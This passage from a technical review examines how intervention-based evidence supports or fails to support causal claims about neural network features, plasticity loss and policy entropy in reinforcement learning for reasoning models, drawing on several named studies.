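Eswar and colleagues claim that the chosen rows are sufficient for refusal, but don't claim that they are necessary. The two attribution methods shared only about 6 to 11 of every 100 top rows, yet the rows from either method produced refusal. Calling one method's rows "the refusal mechanism" would not explain why a largely different set also works.

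Stability is still worth checking, because an unstable ranking changes which features an experiment intervenes on. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied scores for the features of sparse autoencoders. One language model describes a feature in words, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features before and after a new random draw of example texts from the same collection overlapped about as little as random lists would, even though the average scores looked stable. An experiment that ablated the ten best features under one of these methods would have tested a different set after each draw.

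### How the choice of intervention affects the result

A score based on interventions depends on which interventions the researcher performs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Asiaee replaced the 512 neurons in one layer with a smaller set and tested whether the reduced network works the same way as the original. Each test replaces some neuron activations for one image with those for another, in both networks, and checks whether the two networks predict the same digit. Each neuron's activation is replaced with probability p, and fidelity is the share of tests in which the predictions agree.

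| Method of reduction | Neurons kept | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge neurons with learned formulas | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random neurons | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merge neurons with learned formulas | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |

The same reduced network can look nearly perfect or poor depending on how many neurons are swapped. With 256 neurons, p = 0.1 swaps about 26 and p = 0.5 about 128, and neither strength is the correct one. A mild swap often leaves the prediction unchanged, so two networks can agree just because both classify ordinary images well, and even random neurons score 0.954. A severe swap combines half the activity from one image with half from another. Ordinary images may never produce such a mixture, so a failure there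 may be weak evidence about how the network normally operates.

How disagreement is scored also affects fidelity. In one comparison at p = 0.5, counting matching digits gave a fidelity of 0.674 and comparing the full probabilities gave 0.578, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. At p = 0.2 and below, the scoring method made no detectable difference.

Asiaee recommends stating the distribution of interventions in advance and reporting results for several intervention strengths. Researchers tend to look for failures as they go, which biases the average. If someone tests a suspicious intervention five times as often as planned, each of those results should count only a fifth as much, so that the average still reflects the planned distribution. But Asiaee points out that precise statistics can't show that the chosen test captures how the network works.

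### The right answer by the wrong pathway

An intervention can even change the answer exactly as predicted and still give a false picture of the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests how this happens by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

output = max(0, s − b),

where s measures the activity along some direction and b lies just above the highest value of s on any of the test prompts. If that highest value is 3 and b is 3.2, the unit outputs 0 on every ordinary prompt. If an intervention pushes s to 5, the unit outputs 1.8 and can change the answer. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them.

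One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations so that copying the value along it from one prompt to another changes the second prompt's answer to match the first's. Success normally counts as evidence that the model represents gender along that direction. But when the search ran on models with the more easily detectable kinds of hidden pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes drew most of their effect from these planted pathways, because gradient descent could use them more easily than the model's own mechanism.

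The usual safeguard is to check whether the edited activations still look natural. On the gender task, this check was worse than guessing. By two standard distance measures, a success through a hidden pathway looked less natural than a genuine success only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit is enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

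A better check measures how much of the edit's effect disappears when later neurons are held within the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, falling to 0.39 on one task.

These pathways were artificial, so they can't show how common the problem is, which other researchers have disputed since Makelov and colleagues first built an example. In the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers barred the search from the direction it had first found and from the main directions of natural variation, about 30% of that model's successes on matching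 verbs to their subjects depended on such activity. The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways this check can detect. In tests on planted pathways, the check caught 80% to 94% of those that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within its range.

Someone who only wants to control the model's answers may not care whether an edit works through a hidden pathway. But an edit that works through a pathway ordinary text never activates is not evidence that the model normally uses a given direction.

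### What the tests leave open about training

Like the ablation of class-selective neurons, all of these experiments test what a trained model relies on, not what it needed in order to learn. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations makes its predictions worse, but BERT might have been able to learn to predict words without ever representing parts of speech.

The tests also don't cover training a model to raise one of these scores, which would be a new intervention. A reward for concept overlap, for example, might teach a model to activate the same irrelevant features whether or not it reasons first.

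To test whether a property helps a network learn, a researcher could fork a training run into two branches. At every step, the researcher would project the property out of the activations in one branch and remove the same number of random directions in the other. The projection would need regular updating, because the network could start to represent the property along new directions. The network could also store the property in a form that no linear probe detects. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this even without further training, when later layers of BERT recovered information that had been removed from earlier ones.

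## Rival explanations of plasticity loss and the dispute over policy entropy

Most of the experiments so far tested a single metric. Plasticity loss has several rival metrics, and more than one of them may be right. Policy entropy poses a different problem, because researchers have improved language models both by keeping it high and by lowering it.

### Measuring plasticity

Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn new things. It happens most reliably when the relation between inputs and targets keeps changing, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent's targets shift as it improves.

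Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity with short forks. Every 5,000 steps they paused training, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a random function. They did this for ten functions, then resumed the original run. Plasticity is

P = b − average final loss on the random functions,

where b is the loss of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average target.

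Researchers have proposed four main kinds of metric to explain why P falls:

- Dormant neurons are nearly silent on all inputs. If a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for every input, it also passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing.
- Feature rank is the number of directions that a layer's activations effectively fill. A low rank suggests that the network represents few distinct features.
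- Weight norm tends to grow during training. Large weights can make the loss surface sharper, or push parts of the network into ranges where they barely respond to an update.
- Curvature describes the shape of the loss surface at the start of a new task, for example how steep the steepest direction is or how many directions curve at all.

### Does the correlation keep its sign?

Lyle and colleagues reasoned that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction in every setting. They trained 128 agents on simple games in which the agent sees a picture and chooses an action, usually earning a reward for naming the picture's class. The agents differed in their images, reward rules, optimisers and seeds.

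None of the metrics tested had a consistent relationship with plasticity loss, and all the correlations were weak. A larger weight norm went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 pictures but slightly less on MNIST's handwritten digits. The correlation for the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign between the two image sets. For feature rank and the share of inactive neurons, the sign depended on the reward rule.

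Such a reversal does not rule a metric out as a cause, although Lyle and colleagues take it to. In the made-up laboratory, differences in learning rate alone made a harmful metric correlate with better scores, and a change of dataset could likewise reverse the sign of a correlation. A constant sign would not establish causation either, since a common cause may be present in every setting. The screen still shows that none of these metrics can serve alone as a general warning of plasticity loss.

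They also compared two copies of one network. One followed its gradients on a changing task, while the other took random steps of the same length. The steepest curvature grew much faster in the first copy, and learning one example began to interfere with learning others only in that copy. So the direction in which training moves the weights matters, not just their distance from a well-chosen starting point.

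Apart from layer normalisation, predicting a distribution over possible values instead of a single number preserved plasticity best. Weight decay and random perturbations of the weights helped less. Layer normalisation also improved scores across a set of 57 Atari games, though Lyle and colleagues say they can't definitively attribute that gain to plasticity.

### Counterexamples and a failed remedy

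In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) looked for counterexamples to each explanation. They trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images, shuffled the labels at regular intervals, and varied only the activation function, which converts a neuron's input into its output.

Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU (which lets a small part of a negative input through) made more and more errors on later tasks, but networks with the S-shaped tanh function or no non-linearity did not. Feature rank still fell in the tanh networks, so a falling rank isn't sufficient for plasticity loss. Updates grew over time in the leaky ReLU networks, which contradicts the idea that networks stop learning because their updates shrink.

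Lewandowski and colleagues then intervened on feature rank by adding a penalty to keep it high. The penalty worked, but the leaky ReLU network still lost plasticity. Its feature rank and errors both rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

They propose that networks lose *directions* of curvature. Their metric is the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of a task, which is how many of its largest singular values must be added together to exceed 99% of the total. A matrix with singular values 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5 has an effective rank of 3. In four benchmarks, the effective rank tended to fall when plasticity did. This is compatible with the growing sharpness that Lyle and colleagues saw, because a surface can curve more sharply in a few directions while it flattens in the rest.

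The evidence that loss of curvature causes loss of plasticity is mostly that the two coincide. Lewandowski and colleagues found that a penalty keeping the distribution of each layer's weights close to its initial distribution preserved both curvature and plasticity. But the penalty also limits weight growth, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of preserving curvature.

### When several causes operate

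A year later, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that it was a mistake to look for a single cause. They produced plasticity loss in several separate ways.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a network to predict random targets plus a constant, without changing the task during this training. The larger the constant, the worse the network later learned new targets, so large targets alone can damage plasticity. This matters for agents that predict future rewards because those predictions often grow as the agent improves.

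Another experiment varied how abruptly the labels changed by re-randomising between 1% and 100% of them at a time, while keeping the total number of changed labels the same. Changing 10% at a time did much more harm than changing 1%, which did little. After an abrupt change, large gradients push many neurons to one side of their threshold. Some stop activating on any input. Others become active on every input and act as linear units, which add nothing to what the network can represent.

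Weight growth is another mechanism of plasticity loss, and its interaction with silent neurons may explain some of the reversed correlations. A network full of silent neurons passes back little gradient, so its weights stop growing. It can then end with a smaller weight norm than a healthier network, even though a large norm is harmful in other runs.

When a problem has several causes, an intervention on one of them can fail even if that cause is real. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, for example, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They tested a penalty on large weights (L2) and a reward for high feature rank, separately and together.

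| | No reward for rank | Reward for rank |
|---|---|---|
| No L2 penalty | Plasticity lost | Plasticity lost |
| L2 penalty | Plasticity lost | Plasticity kept |

Someone who had tested each remedy alone would have dismissed both. Similarly, the failed rank penalty of Lewandowski and colleagues shows that a high feature rank isn't enough, but rank might still matter once something else has been fixed. If one remedy restores plasticity, that shows only that its target mattered in that network and that no other cause was severe enough to block learning there. Testing remedies in combination, and removing them one at a time from a combination that works, is much more informative than testing each alone.

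In their 2024 study, Lyle and colleagues tested combinations of remedies. Layer normalisation with an L2 penalty prevented plasticity loss in all their classification tests. In experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the same pair failed on one benchmark, MNIST with shuffled pixels.

### Spectral collapse

Prakash and colleagues regard dormant neurons, low feature rank and large weights as aspects of one event, spectral collapse, rather than separate causes. In spectral collapse, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues shrink towards zero before the network fails to learn a new task.

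Their argument starts from a simplified network in which each component of the error shrinks at its own rate. After K steps at learning rate η, the fraction left in a direction with eigenvalue λ is

(1 − ηλ)^K.

With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.69 leaves about 0.1% of the error in its direction, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 leaves 90%. A network with few large eigenvalues can therefore learn a new task in K steps only if nearly all of the error lies in those few directions.

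The combined penalty was meant to keep many eigenvalues large. It preserved plasticity on all four benchmarks, including one with a simulated walking robot on ground whose friction keeps changing. It also kept the spectrum broad, while both the spectrum and plasticity collapsed without it. Other successful remedies also kept the spectrum broad.

This is better evidence than a correlation across untreated runs, but "drives" in the title is too strong a word for what the experiment shows. The penalty acts on weights and features, and the spectrum changes as a result. If large weights and low rank each did damage independently, the combination would still succeed, and the spectrum might only reflect the improvement. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical. Separating the two accounts would require an intervention that broadens the spectrum without changing weight norm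 or feature rank.

### Controlling firing rates

In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) worked with neurons' firing rates, which are easier to set than most metrics. A neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs for which it is active, so a silent neuron is at 0% and one that has become linear is at 100%. They added an adjustable offset to each neuron's input. After every batch, a controller changes the offset by 0.001, raising it if the neuron's recent firing rate is below the target and lowering it if the rate is above.

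In one benchmark, where a network learns to recognise a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes, holding firing rates near 50% gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch whenever new classes arrived. On the ImageNet pairs, the same target raised accuracy by 0.99 percentage points. But those networks already had batch normalisation and an L2 penalty, and showed no substantial plasticity loss without the controller, so that gain may have little to do with plasticity.

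The effect also depended on the rest of the network. Robine and colleagues tried the 50% target with versions of batch and layer normalisation that lack the usual learned scale and shift. The target raised accuracy by 0.19 points with batch normalisation but lowered it by 0.53 with layer normalisation. Without the target, the layer-normalised networks had firing rates spread over the whole range and were the most accurate of all on this benchmark.

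Robine and colleagues compared firing rates with four older metrics on the same runs. The spectral norm in the table below is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input.

| Metric | ImageNet pairs | Growing set of CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant neurons | Most common in ordinary training | Most common in ordinary training and one failed remedy |
| Size of weights | Reflected whether the network had batch normalisation | Smallest where most neurons were dormant |
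| Spectral norm | Ordinary training ranked only fifth | Highest where most neurons were dormant |
| Effective rank | Lowest in ordinary training | No clear order |

Dormancy held up fairly well. Its main weakness is that it misses neurons that are always on. Weight size, spectral norm and effective rank each behaved differently on the two benchmarks, much as they did in the 2023 sign test.

The failed remedy was ReDO, which periodically resets dormant neurons. Networks trained with it on CIFAR-100 ended with 62.3% of neurons dormant, compared with 50.0% in ordinary training, and were less accurate. Because ReDO did not reduce dormancy, it failed the manipulation check, and its poor accuracy is not evidence against dormancy as a cause of plasticity loss.

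The result for weights suggests that causation can also run in the opposite direction, from dormancy to small weights. Across eight methods on CIFAR-100, those that produced smaller weights tended to have more dormant neurons (rank correlation −0.95). Robine and colleagues explain that the small weights in these networks were a consequence of dormancy, because a dormant neuron receives no gradient to counteract weight decay.

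### A formula for policy entropy

Policy entropy matters in the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. At each token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all possible next tokens. It is near zero when the model is almost certain what to write, and researchers average it over many tokens.

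Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training, while the test score R rises and then levels off. They fitted

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants. As H falls, exp(H) falls and the score rises. At H = 0 the formula gives a ceiling of b − a.

Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and the entropy H starts at 0.5. The score starts at 0.37 and can't exceed 0.5. When 73% of the entropy has gone, H is 0.135 and the score is 0.47, so the model has made 78% of its possible gain. These proportions are close to what Cui and colleagues saw across eleven models, where 73% of the entropy disappeared and 76% of the improvement arrived in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training.

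They conclude that the model trades entropy for performance and stops improving when the entropy runs out. But time is a confounder here, as it was for the gap between training and held-out accuracy, so a good fit doesn't show that entropy affects the score.

Cui and colleagues also give a reason why entropy might fall as a by-product of learning. A model that chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If training rewards the likelier answer and raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20, whereas rewarding the rarer answer and raising its probability to 0.2 increases entropy to 0.50. In practice, the rewarded tokens are mostly ones to which the model already gave high probability, so ordinary learning lowers entropy.

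### Keeping entropy high, and driving it down

Cui and colleagues tested two ways to slow the fall in policy entropy. Both identify the tokens that contribute most to the fall, which are those with both high probability and high reward. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training library's documentation of these methods, compares them with the standard algorithm, GRPO, and with a version of GRPO that lets an update raise a token's probability by more. The scores are percentages, and the averages cover seven mathematics tests.

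| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME24 | 32B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Looser upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Once the GRPO model's entropy had levelled off, the KL-Cov model's entropy was more than ten times as high, and the KL-Cov model scored consistently better. This contradicts a causal reading of the formula, under which higher entropy should lower the score. The formula describes runs without an intervention on entropy, and the intervention changed the relationship between entropy and score.

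Other researchers have lowered entropy and reported gains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the entire reward, so the model learns to be more certain without feedback on whether its answers are right.

This can help some models and harm others. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the model more certain and raises the probability of the right answer to 0.69. If the right answer starts at 0.3 and the wrong one at 0.7, the same operation lowers the right answer to 0.16. Entropy falls in both cases, but accuracy improves only when the model's most likely answer is the right one.

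*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when models check their own work. The method therefore adds a bonus for tokens with high entropy, but passes no gradient through the entropy. The bonus strengthens what the model does at uncertain points instead of pushing it to be more uncertain, so a gain from this method wouldn't show that higher entropy was responsible.

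### Random rewards

With ordinary rewards, learning to solve problems also lowers entropy, which makes the two hard to separate. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separated them by rewarding each answer on a coin toss, regardless of whether it was correct.

They switched clipping on or off to change entropy. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so rare tokens can gain less probability per update. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the limit on probability increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it.

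For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. In training with clipping on harder competition problems, the Qwen model's accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs without meaningful improvement, while the Llama model and a stronger 32-billion-parameter model improved steadily early on. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating on likely answers helps a model that is usually right but reinforces the mistakes of one that is usually wrong, as in the calculation above.

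They conclude that entropy and performance have no *deterministic* causal relationship. The experiments support this, since accuracy rose in some runs where entropy rose and in others where clipping lowered entropy. But the experiments don't show that entropy has no effect, because clipping also limits the size of updates and prevents exploding gradients, which could have helped or harmed accuracy in either condition.

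### Cause, by-product or resource

The by-product explanation of policy entropy rests on the mechanism Cui and colleagues describe, which explains the original correlation well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, adds more recent support. It describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged. If Clip-Cov steadies accuracy in such a run, it must do so by some means other than keeping entropy from falling. The same source reports that Clip-Cov doesn't hold entropy at a target, and that one run with it did well early on before its answers became drastically shorter.

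The evidence that policy entropy affects scores comes from experiments that changed entropy deliberately. But scores have improved both when entropy was raised and when it was lowered, and every method also changed something else. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov alter which tokens the model learns from, and a reward for confidence also trains the model on its own most probable answers.

The conflicting results are easiest to explain if entropy is a resource whose best level varies. A model that often gets a problem wrong needs variety to find better answers, while one that is usually right gains from committing to its answers. The looser limit in the table fits this pattern. It raised the 32B model's score by 13.8 points on the competition problems of AIME24, where the model had scored 21.8%, and lowered it by 7.0 points on MATH-500, where it had scored 84.2%. However, KL-Cov raised the AIME24 score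 without lowering the MATH-500 score, so the amount of entropy can't be all that matters. The best level may also depend on which outcome is measured. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

A direct test would start several branches from a shared checkpoint and hold entropy at a different level in each, but none of these experiments did so. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) offers a possible way to control entropy through the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model tries less likely tokens during training. Raising the temperature counteracts entropy collapse, but it also changes the answers the model learns from. A useful placebo for Clip-Cov would be a branch that leaves the same number of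 tokens, chosen at random, out of each update. If that branch improved as much as Clip-Cov while its entropy still collapsed, the benefit would come from restricting the updates rather than from preserving entropy.
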